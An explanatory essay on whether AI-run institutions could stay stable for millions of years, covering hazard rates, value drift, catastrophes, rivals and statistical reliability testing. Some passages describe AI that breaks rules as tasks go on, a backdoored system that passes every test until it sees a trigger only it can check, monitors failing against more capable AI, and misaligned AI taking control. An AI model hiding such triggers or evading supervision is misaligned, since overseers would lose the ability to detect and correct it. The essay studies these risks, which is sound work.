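The formula works because two runs together face twice the cumulative hazard of one. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), a single run on a task twice as long faces the same total. The single task needs to be only 1.4 times as long if the hazard rises during the run (k = 2), but four times as long if it falls (k = 0.5).

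Zhao applied the test to two sets of METR's records. No model showed a clearly falling hazard in the main analyses. In the older set, all five leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer set, three of the five models with enough data did. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the newer tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

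These results depend on three assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm: repeated runs succeed or fail independently, the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If long tasks are harder for AI than the time humans take suggests, the data could show the same pattern even if the hazard does not rise within a task. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

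Whatever the answer, it applies to hours of work, not the age of an institution. If a river board starts a new run for every dispute, each run begins at hour zero, so a hazard that rises during runs would not make the board less safe in year 300 than in year 3. Failures in METR's data are also unsuccessful tasks, which are much less serious than an agent adopting a new goal.

The dispute matters for deciding how often to restart an agent. Suppose an operator splits a long job into four equal runs, and the handovers cause no errors. The split cuts the job's cumulative hazard to a quarter if k is 2, leaves it unchanged if k is 1, and doubles it if k is 0.5. The same is true of replacing machine parts early.

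### What it costs to stay unchanged

Forethought suggests giving more power to systems that have hardly changed than to systems that have acted and learned for a long time. The simplest method is to reset an AI system often to a state that the operator has tested thoroughly. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, describes a more extreme version, in which a virtual world of digital people resets whenever any key feature changes. He considers lock-in of this kind a frightening possibility by default.

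An agent that forgets has to relearn its job. If it needs a month to learn the valley's customs and the operator resets it once a year, it spends about 8% of its time as a novice. Resetting it every two months raises that to half. Written notes from its predecessor would shorten the training, but the experiments on memory and inherited records show that notes can bring the drift back. The operator therefore has to discard useful experience, accept some risk of inherited drift, or check the notes carefully. Forethought proposes experiments to find the smallest change that gives a trusted system a needed skill, followed by tests of the result, but this could take a lot of work for every skill.

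For difficult or important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system and ask them to judge. Each copy would receive a different summary of the situation, with the arguments in a different order. If the verdict depended on the order, something would be wrong. A fresh copy has no history of drift, but it still needs to understand the case. A copy first started after 10,000 years would have to learn about a world it hardly recognised, and that learning could itself change its values. Whoever wrote the summaries could also influence the verdict.

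It can be hard to tell whether a changed judgment is drift or a sensible response to new facts. Forethought offers a test in which a less-informed copy of the AI hears a fair summary of what the better-informed copy wants. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, that suggests drift. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how models learn after their first training, likewise treats continuing alignment as deciding which values to keep, update or apply only in some settings. Error correction cannot settle which values belong in each group, so someone has to decide.

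Less-informed copies could also supervise better-informed ones and block any catastrophic action, even if they could not judge every detail. But they may reject good decisions that they do not understand, and training may make the newer systems harder to follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that when identical models were trained separately on the same new task, using reinforcement learning with checkable answers, they became harder for one another to read. It also proves that limiting this drift in language limits the reward the model can expect to earn. The theorem concerns language and does not show that values must drift as competence grows, but it suggests that older copies may struggle to supervise newer ones in the fields where the newer ones have learned most.

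Majority votes require running extra copies and, as the previous section explained, can correct only random drift.

The most conservative remedy is to limit what the systems learn. An institution could refuse to investigate unnecessary technology or philosophy, and train weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from the other systems. In the extreme, it could halt technological progress and all other social change, so that it never faced a dilemma its founders had not considered. But Forethought notes that if it stopped too early, it might never be able to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Refusing to learn could also leave it helpless against a new danger long before then.

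Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution willing to use all these methods could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. But if AI systems have interests that matter morally, repeatedly resetting and testing them might do enormous harm.

### An argument that misleads every copy

In an online discussion, a reader of the Forethought report raised a difficult case about a hypothetical civilisation that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new arrangement of matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but most of the civilisation's AI systems share a reasoning flaw that leads them to accept it, and they begin producing something else.

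Resets and fresh copies would not help here, because a fresh copy would have the same flaw and accept the same argument. Specifying the goal more precisely, for example as one particular arrangement of matter, is not enough either. The reader pointed out that the original design might already be flawed, and that the AI systems could still accept a bad argument about how to produce as much of that arrangement as possible.

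Finnveden broadly agreed. He wrote that if a civilisation wants to keep thinking about its values, the reliability of that thinking is an open question. Such a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and ask many people and AI systems to review each argument. His best guess was that competent civilisations aiming for correct answers would probably reach them, at least where correctness is well defined.

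Finnveden wrote that a civilisation that did not want to take this risk could be "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology, and none would work on anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed a bad idea. The reader doubted that the separation could work, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely. The reader also thought the expected loss of value from lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was feasible, for example if the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value.

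The evidence on shared errors in the previous section supports part of the objection, since a review by many similar models may fail when an argument exploits a weakness they share. Finnveden's proposal to repeat the reasoning under different conditions would expose a flaw that depended on those conditions, but not one that appeared every time. A filter for dangerous arguments has a similar problem, because someone must first recognise that an argument is dangerous. But the objection does not show that every AI system is vulnerable to such an argument, or how often an institution would encounter one.

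### Does drift make the hazard rise with age?

Drift within a run need not cause wear-out in the institution. GPT-5 mini broke its rule more often as the tasks went on, but a new run with clean files would begin from the original state. If every run is short and nothing passes to the next, the institution's hazard from drift stays level over the centuries. Each reset removes the risk added by drift, but any risk in the original state remains.

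Drift that passes through memory or training can accumulate. Suppose an operator updates a model every ten years for a million years, starting each time from the latest version. If each of the 100,000 updates shifts the model's values by the same small amount in a random direction, the typical total shift is about 316 times as large as a single one, because the total grows with the square root of the number of updates. If every shift is in the same direction, the total is 100,000 times as large. Tests that compare each version only with its predecessor might miss this drift because each shift is small. Such tests resemble Kijima's type I repairs, which can remove only the wear since the previous repair.

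The operator can avoid this build-up by starting each update from the original model and training it on everything it now needs to know. This resets the model's values, but as the world moves further from what the original model learned, each update requires more training, which creates more chances for those values to change.

An invented calculation shows how staying competent competes with staying the same. Suppose the yearly risk of a fatal mistake is zero just after an update and then rises by one in a million each year as the model goes out of date. Each update also has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a fatal change in values. If the operator updates every T years, the average hazard per year is

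0.000001 × T/2 + 0.00005/T

The best interval between updates is ten years, which gives a hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year. Updating every five or twenty years would raise the hazard by a quarter. Even at the best interval, the hazard is about a hundred times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a million years. To reach that chance, the operator would have to make both risks about a hundred times smaller.

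On these assumptions the average hazard stays constant, so regular updates have replaced wear-out with random failure. But if each update becomes riskier because the original model has more to learn, the lowest achievable hazard rises with the square root of the update risk, doubling when that risk quadruples. The rise would stop if the world stopped changing, which might largely happen at technological maturity. Until then, resetting a model to its original values would not necessarily return the institution's hazard to its original level.

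## Which sources of failure would remain?

Even if an operator could keep the hardware in repair, preserve the data and prevent drift, an AI-enforced arrangement might still end because of a war, a vote to end it, an asteroid impact or the death of the Sun. Independent hazards add, so the largest of these would account for most of the residual hazard, which is the hazard that remains after maintenance, redundancy and error correction.

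Suppose the largest remaining source of failure carries a risk of 1 in a million a year, and four others carry 1 in 100 million each. The arrangement has a 35% chance of lasting a million years. Eliminating all four small risks would raise this only to 37%, while cutting the large one to a tenth of its size would raise it to 87%.

Adding hazards in this way underestimates the danger if one disaster can set off another. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give the example of a minor asteroid impact that a government mistakes for a nuclear attack and responds to by launching its own weapons.

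### Natural catastrophes

Forethought cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. That is about one in a million a year. At that rate, an institution exposed to the same dangers would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if nothing else could end it.

Forethought argues that an institution run by AI systems would be much less exposed to natural threats than people are. Germs cannot infect computers. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy during those years. Future technology could also probably detect and deflect asteroids. An object large enough to melt the Earth's surface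 would destroy machines too, but such impacts are much rarer than the one that killed the dinosaurs. Something like a computer virus could arise by accident, but biological evolution depends on copying errors, and error correction would remove nearly all such errors in computers.

These preparations would have to work almost every time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates of how often volcanoes eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material: once in 1.1 million years and once in 17,000 years. At the higher rate, about 59 such eruptions would occur in a million years. A 90% chance of surviving them all would require each eruption to have no more than about a 1 in 560 chance of being fatal. The emergency power supply would stand idle for thousands of years between eruptions, and idle equipment can deteriorate unnoticed. Machines may also be vulnerable to events that hardly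 harm people, such as solar storms that damage power grids.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the total natural risk of human extinction without listing every danger. Modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. If their risk of extinction had been a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%, so higher rates are unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

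These figures are upper bounds on the rate of human extinction from natural causes, not estimates of it. They apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or diminished, so they exclude nuclear weapons and AI. Human extinction is also a different event from the end of an institution. An eruption could bring down every government on Earth but leave enough people for the species to recover, while an AI-enforced arrangement might outlast the people it governs. Even if the arrangement's own risk of ending were at most 1 in 870,000 per year, its chance of lasting a million years could be as low as 32%.

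A record of survival can mislead, because nobody is left to study the cases that ended badly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that accounting for this bias raises their upper bounds on the hazard by less than a factor of two if the ability to study one's own past arises by chance in a single step. The effect is small because, at a high hazard, the few species that develop the ability must do so early, so they look back on a short history. The bias would be severe only if developing the ability always took close to 200,000 years, which the researchers consider implausible.

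### Catastrophes that would reach every copy

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) puts an upper limit on the rate of outside events that permanently sterilise a planet. The hardest to rule out is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. It would arrive without warning, and keeping copies of an AI system around nearby stars would offer no protection.

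Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that a habitable planet suffers such an event less than once per billion years on average. A planet would then have at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding one for a million years. The limit gives no assurance over a trillion years, because it would allow about a thousand such events.

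Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, calls the inference a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike only planets that already exist, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time does not depend on when it formed, so the Earth's age is not evidence of how often catastrophes happen. The inference works only if catastrophes also prevent later planets from forming. Kent is right that asteroids and black holes generally do not, but Tegmark and Bostrom have separate evidence about those, including measured impact rates and the survival of very old stars. Vacuum decay arguably would prevent it, since no habitable planet could form in a region it had already destroyed.

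The hazard of vacuum decay could also rise with the age of the universe. Suppose bubbles of the new state appear at a constant rate per unit of volume. The longer the universe has existed, the larger the region from which a bubble could have reached any given place. Tegmark and Bostrom report that while matter or radiation dominates the expansion of space, the survival probability is

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)⁴)

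where τ is a timescale. This is a Weibull distribution with a shape of 4, so each doubling of the universe's age multiplies the hazard by eight. Once dark energy dominates, the hazard levels off.

Neither set of ceilings covers disasters that an institution causes with its own inventions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks of extinction are probably greater than natural ones, and they note that nuclear weapons would have seemed extremely implausible a century ago. Tegmark and Bostrom do extend their ceiling to particle accelerators, arguing that cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least a thousand times as often. Kent replies that the factor is only ten under sufficiently cautious assumptions. This kind of comparison can't be made for a technology that does something nature never does.

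### The Sun and the end of usable energy

The Sun brightens steadily as it ages, which limits how long anything on Earth can last. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, simulated the effect on the climate. If rocks absorb more carbon dioxide as the planet warms, temperatures stay level but plants eventually starve for lack of it; otherwise, the heat kills them. Depending on these assumptions and on how hardy plants are, plant life ends 1.35 to 1.87 billion years from now, with the upper end about when the Earth would lose its oceans. Haqq-Misra and Wolf expect the Sun to swell and probably engulf the Earth in about 5 billion years, while Forethought gives 7 to 8 billion.

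Machines do not need plants, so they might last somewhat longer, but they would have to shed heat on a planet that was losing its oceans. The hazard rises without limit as the deadline approaches, and lowering the other hazards cannot offset this rise.

This is not wear-out by the test in the first section, because an arrangement founded just before the deadline would be no safer than an old one. But a single arrangement that covers the whole world has only one founding date, so its hazard would still rise as it aged.

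The institution could escape this deadline by leaving Earth. Forethought considers millions of years more than enough time to reach other solar systems. If survival is the only aim, it suggests settling just a few nearby systems, so that messages take only a few years. More distant colonies would each keep a copy of the original values, and rules written in advance would settle any differences if they met again. This works only if each colony prevents drift on its own, because colonies thousands of light years apart could not correct one another quickly.

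The second law of thermodynamics implies that even a civilisation spread across the stars would run out of usable energy. Repairing machines and correcting errors both consume energy, so maintenance would make it run out sooner. An institution could delay this by using energy more slowly, but could not prevent it. Forethought also mentions that an event could disrupt the whole universe, such as a Big Rip, in which the expansion of space tears everything apart. Standard cosmology does not predict a Big Rip.

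### Opponents who learn

Unlike an asteroid, a human or AI opponent can look for weak points, wait for the day when the defences are weakest, attack every site at once and learn from each failed attempt. Calculations that treat failures as independent accidents therefore cannot be used to estimate the danger from an opponent, who may be trying to make several safeguards fail together.

Suppose opponents attack an institution once a year, and the first attack has a 1 in a billion chance of success. If neither side learns anything, the institution has a 99.9% chance of surviving a million years of attacks. If the opponents learn enough from each failure to add another 1 in a billion to the next attack's chance of success, the institution has an even chance of falling within about 37,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 200,000. If the defenders learn instead, so that the nth attack's chance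 of success is 1 in a billion divided by n, the institution's chance of falling within a million years is about 1 in 70 million.

So the hazard rises or falls with age depending on who learns faster. An institution that repeatedly resets its AI systems or limits what they may learn, in order to prevent drift, could fall behind opponents who accept no such limits. If opponents stole a copy of one of its systems, they could rehearse an attack on it thousands of times, and every system in the same state would then be vulnerable.

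An AI system inside the institution could also turn against it. Forethought considers a system that behaves well until it receives a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers may be unable to find them, so the system would pass every test. Forethought suggests supervising any system that receives an input of this kind, or inspecting its internal computations for signs of the plan. It thinks that an institution willing to commit the necessary resources could more likely than not develop AI that is transparent enough for this.

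### Could one power remain unchallenged?

Forethought deals with rivals and rebels mainly by assuming that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce as many reliably aligned AI systems as it needs. Because the institution would not depend on human staff, people could bring it down only by attacking it, and AI systems could watch for attacks.

In the most extreme version, a separate AI system watches each person constantly. Forethought estimates that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That comes to about $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a world with advanced AI might be much richer.

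Forethought doubts that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. Forethought is most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. Surveillance could also fail if the AI systems being monitored were more capable than those monitoring them. The institution might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own, and anyone who evaded the ban would gain an advantage.

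A more basic objection is that no one may ever achieve uncontested dominance. If several powers develop advanced AI at a similar pace, each can still threaten the others, however firmly it controls its own population. Better technology does not obviously remove that threat, because it improves weapons as well as defences.

The risk of a nuclear exchange gives a rough idea of the hazard among armed rivals. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates this risk at about 0.1% to 2% a year when countries keep their weapons on high alert. Even 0.1% is nearly 10,000 times the highest hazard that allows a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

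The estimate multiplies the rate of dangerous incidents by the chance that an incident escalates to war. The record contains only eight incidents, seven of them during the Cold War, and none escalated. Alfano acknowledges that the results therefore depend mainly on the escalation chances he assumed. A nuclear exchange would not necessarily end every institution, and better controls could lower the risk substantially. Still, the hazard of war would have to fall enormously before any arrangement in a world of rivals could be expected to last a million years.

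Forethought suggests that rival states could agree to jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between their goals, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. No state would then have to rely on another's promises. Forethought thinks reaching such an agreement would be much harder than providing the resources for stability. Rivals might also remain in a lasting stalemate if attacking always did the attacker more harm than good. But each would have to keep up with the others' weapons, so none could protect its values from drift by ceasing to learn.

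Dominance on Earth would not protect an institution from a stronger alien civilisation. Forethought cites modelling in which the first sighting of aliens is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. The hazard is therefore very low for the next few million years, but may rise much later. The outcome of contact would depend on whether a civilisation can conquer territory that another already occupies. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its own cluster of galaxies by then would no longer face this hazard, because it would never meet an outsider.

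### Faults from the founding

If an institution's AI systems start with the wrong goal, its founders have already failed, however long the institution lasts. If the chance of this is 5%, no amount of maintenance can raise the chance of preserving the intended goal above 95%. That 5% is also about half the total risk allowed for a 90% chance of success.

Other faults cause no harm until an unusual situation triggers them. If the operators find and fix these faults faster than new situations expose them, the hazard falls with age, as in the early-failure phase of the bathtub curve. Forethought suggests that an institution could become stable gradually. It might first invest enough to last a few decades and use that time to extend its expected life to centuries. For example, if the yearly hazard started at 0.5% and halved every ten years, it would fall below 1 in 10 million after about 156 years.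 The total risk of failure over that period would be about 7%.

Forethought thinks aligning AI systems for this purpose would be easier than solving the alignment problem in general. The systems would need only human-level ability, and their values would not have to match the founders' exactly. A dominant institution could also use slow, expensive methods, because it could stop anyone else from using unaligned AI. If the dominance assumption failed and several powers were competing, this last advantage would disappear and design faults would become more likely.

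Forethought expects that if nobody solves alignment in time, misaligned AI systems will take control. The founders' arrangement would then fail, although the AI systems might create a lasting one of their own.

### Changes that the rules allow

Whoever holds authority over an institution may decide to change it. Suppose a river charter lets the towns vote every ten years on whether to dissolve the board, and each vote has a 1% chance of passing. The board then has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.004% chance of lasting ten thousand. Repairs cannot improve these odds, and the towns may not want them to, since the charter is meant to let them dissolve a board that no longer serves them.

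Forethought thinks it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Preventing revolutions wouldn't necessarily leave people powerless, because they could still change the system by voting.

A society can lose its openness through its own procedures, for instance if voters give one leader permanent power. Forethought notes that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. To stay open for a million years, a society would therefore need at least one rule that no vote could change, such as the rule that voting continues, and that rule would need as much protection as a dictator's commands would.

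### Which remedies conflict

| Source of failure | Available estimate | How the hazard changes with age | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters on Earth | About 1 in a million a year for humanity (Ord); probably below 1 in 870,000 (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | Roughly constant | Energy that does not depend on sunlight, asteroid deflection, sites in space |
| Vacuum decay | Below 1 in a billion a year (Tegmark and Bostrom; Kent disputes the method) | Constant or rising with the age of the universe | Nothing known |
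| The Sun | Plant life ends in 1.35 to 1.87 billion years (Haqq-Misra and Wolf) | Rises towards a deadline | Leaving Earth |
| End of usable energy | No firm date | Rises towards a deadline | Slower use, which only postpones it |
| Rival powers | 0.1% to 2% a year for nuclear war on high alert (Alfano) | Depends on weapons and politics | Dominance or an enforceable agreement |
| Rebels and insiders | None | Rises if opponents learn faster than defenders | Surveillance, supervision, continued learning |
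| Alien civilisations | First sighting probably billions of years away (Forethought) | Very low at first, may rise, then disappears | Strong defences, if defence is possible |
| Faulty design or goal | None | Partly fixed at the start; falls if operators repair hidden faults | Testing and gradual transfer of power |
| Value drift and shared faults | None | Constant, or rising if errors accumulate | Resets, varied designs, limits on learning |
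| Accidents with new technology | None | Depends on the pace of invention | Less research |
| Deliberate change | None | Depends on the rules | Fewer powers to amend them |

Ordinary precautions could greatly reduce the danger from most natural disasters. There is no known way to prevent vacuum decay or the end of usable energy, and no defence is certain to work against a stronger alien civilisation. The Sun unavoidably limits an institution's lifespan only if the institution stays on Earth.

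An institution could remove some of the other risks only by giving up something valuable. It could reduce drift by limiting what its AI systems learn, prevent deliberate change by banning amendments to its rules, and avoid accidents with new technology by no longer inventing any. But if it stopped inventing too early, it could be stranded on Earth, as the previous section noted, and a ban on amendments would leave no lawful way to correct a mistake in the original goal.

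How much this conflict matters depends on how long the institution is meant to last. To last a million years, an institution that faced no rivals could stop developing and accept a somewhat greater risk from asteroids. To last several billion years, it would have to develop the means to leave Earth before it could stop, and so take on the risks of learning and invention that this involves.

The hazards from hidden design faults and from opponents with future technology are unknown, as is the chance of a remaining form of drift that nobody has thought of. A blank in the table's estimates column does not mean that the risk is small, and one of these unknown hazards could be the largest.

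### How confident are Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less certain that an institution could align its AI systems and keep them aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but acknowledge that they have not identified and ruled out every possible source of drift.

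They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, though they don't give a probability. Such a civilisation could stop developing altogether, they argue, which would make changes in values fairly easy to avoid. Their confidence therefore applies best to a society willing to give up economic growth and technological progress.

Over billions or trillions of years, they add the difficulty of space travel and the possibility of unexpected physical events as sources of failure, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. They consider alien civilisations the most likely cause of disruption. Leaving those aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they give "at least 20%" as an example of how plausible they consider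 such stability. That figure is the probability that such a society is feasible, not that anyone will build one.

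## Could anyone establish that the hazard is near zero?

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an arrangement needs a hazard of no more than roughly 1 in 10 million a year. Observation alone could not establish a hazard that low on any human timescale, because it would take about 30 million years without a failure. Anyone who claims such a low hazard has to rely on a model of why failures are so rare, and anyone who predicts decay thousands of years from now also relies on a model.

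### The rule of three

If the hazard is constant at h per year, the chance of n years without a failure is e^(−hn). The usual 95% upper bound is the hazard at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−hn) = 0.05, so h = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A century without failure therefore supports only the claim that the hazard is below about 3% a year. At 3%, an arrangement would have a 5% chance of lasting another century. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million a year would require 3/0.0000001, or 30 million, years without failure.

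*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. This means that a less safe car would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality, not that there is a 95% probability that the car is safe enough.

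### Testing software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft and trains. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for airliner systems and one in a trillion hours for a train's safety processor. The airliner limit is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

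*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten. The system's yearly hazard is about 1 in 1.1 million, which is still eight times too high for the million-year arrangement.

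Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Forethought's suggestion that an institution could become stable gradually would need an extrapolation like this. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

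Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and only another long period without failures would rule that out.

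### When copies can stand in for years

If 300,000 identical arrangements each ran for a century without failing, they would supply the 30 million failure-free years, provided they all had the same constant hazard and failed independently. But pooling systems can still yield too few years of observation to support a claim. *Keeping Bits Safe* describes a hypothetical company that claims its storage systems run for an average of 2.4 million years before losing data. If the company watched all 200,000 systems it ever sold for ten years each, it would collect 2 million system-years. Even with no losses, the rule of three would support an average of only about 670,000 years.

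Shared causes of failure are a more serious problem. A century without failures across 300,000 copies gives only one century of evidence about events that strike every copy at once, so the upper bound on the rate of those events stays at 3% a year. In the beta-factor model, extra copies improve the estimate of separate failures but not of shared ones. Shared failures are the ones that matter for an arrangement that covers the whole world, because only an event that reached all of it would end it.

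Butler and Finelli show how even a century of testing can miss a fault shared by redundant programs. Suppose a system votes among three versions of a program, and each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them should fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But suppose they share a fault that raises the true rate to 1 in 10 million hours. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate more than 300-fold.

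Some systems have shown very high reliability after many copies were used for years. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches in the United States. Before a large outage on January 15, 1990, the switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year.

### A rise that begins after the record ends

Wear-out is harder to rule out than a high constant hazard, because running more copies adds observations only at ages the copies have reached. If 300,000 copies run for a century without failing, the rule of three limits each copy's cumulative hazard up to age 100 to about 1 in 100,000. The implied limit at later ages depends on the shape of the hazard. The table gives the worst case consistent with this record for four Weibull shapes, assuming independent failures.

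| Weibull shape | Hazard with age | Age by which half would fail | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 480 billion years | 99.9% |
| 1 | Constant | 6.9 million years | 90% |
| 1.5 | Rises gently | 170,000 years | 0.005% |
| 3 | Rises steeply | 4,100 years | Practically zero |

The same record is therefore consistent with an arrangement that would probably last a million years and with one that would probably fail within 5,000. Amer and Long had records on half a million disk drives, but their fitted models still differed by up to 18 percentage points in predicted survival to fifteen years.

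These Weibull hazards at least start to rise on the first day, but some causes of failure leave no early trace. If a river board's charter becomes unworkable when the reservoir silts up in year 150, no one could learn this from a century of records, however many boards share the charter. Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that if the failure rate varies over time, engineers would have to estimate it separately for each age of interest. They consider it unrealistic to expect this to succeed, since testing is infeasible even for a constant rate.

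### What someone has to believe beforehand

Bayesian statistics combines a record with what people believed before they saw it. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who treats every constant failure rate as equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, this observer gives the system a chance of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of lasting a further time t. The system has even odds of doubling its age, and an arrangement that has lasted a century has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting another million years.

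They concede that such ignorance is unrealistic, but the conclusion must then depend mostly on real prior knowledge. In their example, an observer tests a program for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. Under one prior belief that leads to this conclusion, the program already has a 46% chance of running that long before the test, which adds only four percentage points. The same proportions apply to an arrangement that has gone a century without failure and has a target of 100,000 years.

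Few people can state a full set of prior beliefs about a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for less, such as how confident they are that the system meets its design goal. It then searches all the prior beliefs that fit this answer and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence θ that the hazard is no higher than ε, and wants confidence c that it is no higher than a looser limit p. When the rates are small, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives the failure-free time required as about

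n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))]/(p − ε)

The numerator is the distance between the odds the assessor wants and the odds they started with. To reach 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles, while one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. A clean record of any length cannot support a limit below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower one.

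The formula gives discouraging results for an arrangement. If p is 1 in 10 million a year and ε is a hundred times lower, someone who starts with 90% confidence needs 7.5 million failure-free years to reach 95%. To reach 95% after just a century, they would have to start at 94.99995%.

Updates make the record less useful. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven the necessary 69 million miles and then receives new software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. Beyond some point, a longer record for the old version increases the miles the new one needs, because it suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe but provides little evidence about the new one.

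*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more pessimistic about machine learning. It says data from earlier versions are probably unusable for a reliability claim, because engineers cannot explain well enough how the models work. Engineers who retrained a system's models every ten years might therefore never have more than ten years of directly relevant evidence.

Successive successes may also not be separate pieces of evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. If an assessor doubts that the monitor's decisions succeed or fail independently, a lengthening clean record at first raises the confidence they can justify, but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean only that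 the car has stayed in easy conditions, and a long peace could similarly make an institution look more reliable than it is.

Salako and Muhammad also found that a log of failures can be misleading if it doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, restoring confidence required roughly 10 billion more successes in an analysis that ignored the type of failure, but about 10 trillion in one that included it. These results apply only between major software updates or changes in the environment.

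### Stress tests and simulated time

Engineers can make hardware age faster by running it hot or at a high voltage, which can reveal wear-out before it appears in service. For example, a year of testing at 90°C can represent about five years of electromigration at 70°C in a chip's copper wiring. But engineers have to assume, without testing it, that the same mechanism will dominate under normal conditions and that there is no slower one that heat does not speed up.

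Such tests can at least expose a bad assumption. *Keeping Bits Safe* describes a simulated archive whose designers had largely assumed that drives fail at the same rate whether they are always on or mostly off. A later accelerated test of drives that were almost always off found that some 3.5-inch models kept data for much less time than 2.5-inch models with the same recording technology.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some measurable stress becomes too great, so testers have no equivalent of temperature to raise. But a computer can run through its decisions faster than they would arise in use. Suppose an AI system settles one dispute a day for a river board, and a single wrong ruling would be fatal. By the rule of three, showing that the hazard from wrong rulings is below 1 in 10 million a year would take about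 11 billion correct rulings. At a tenth of a second each, a thousand computers could produce them in under two weeks.

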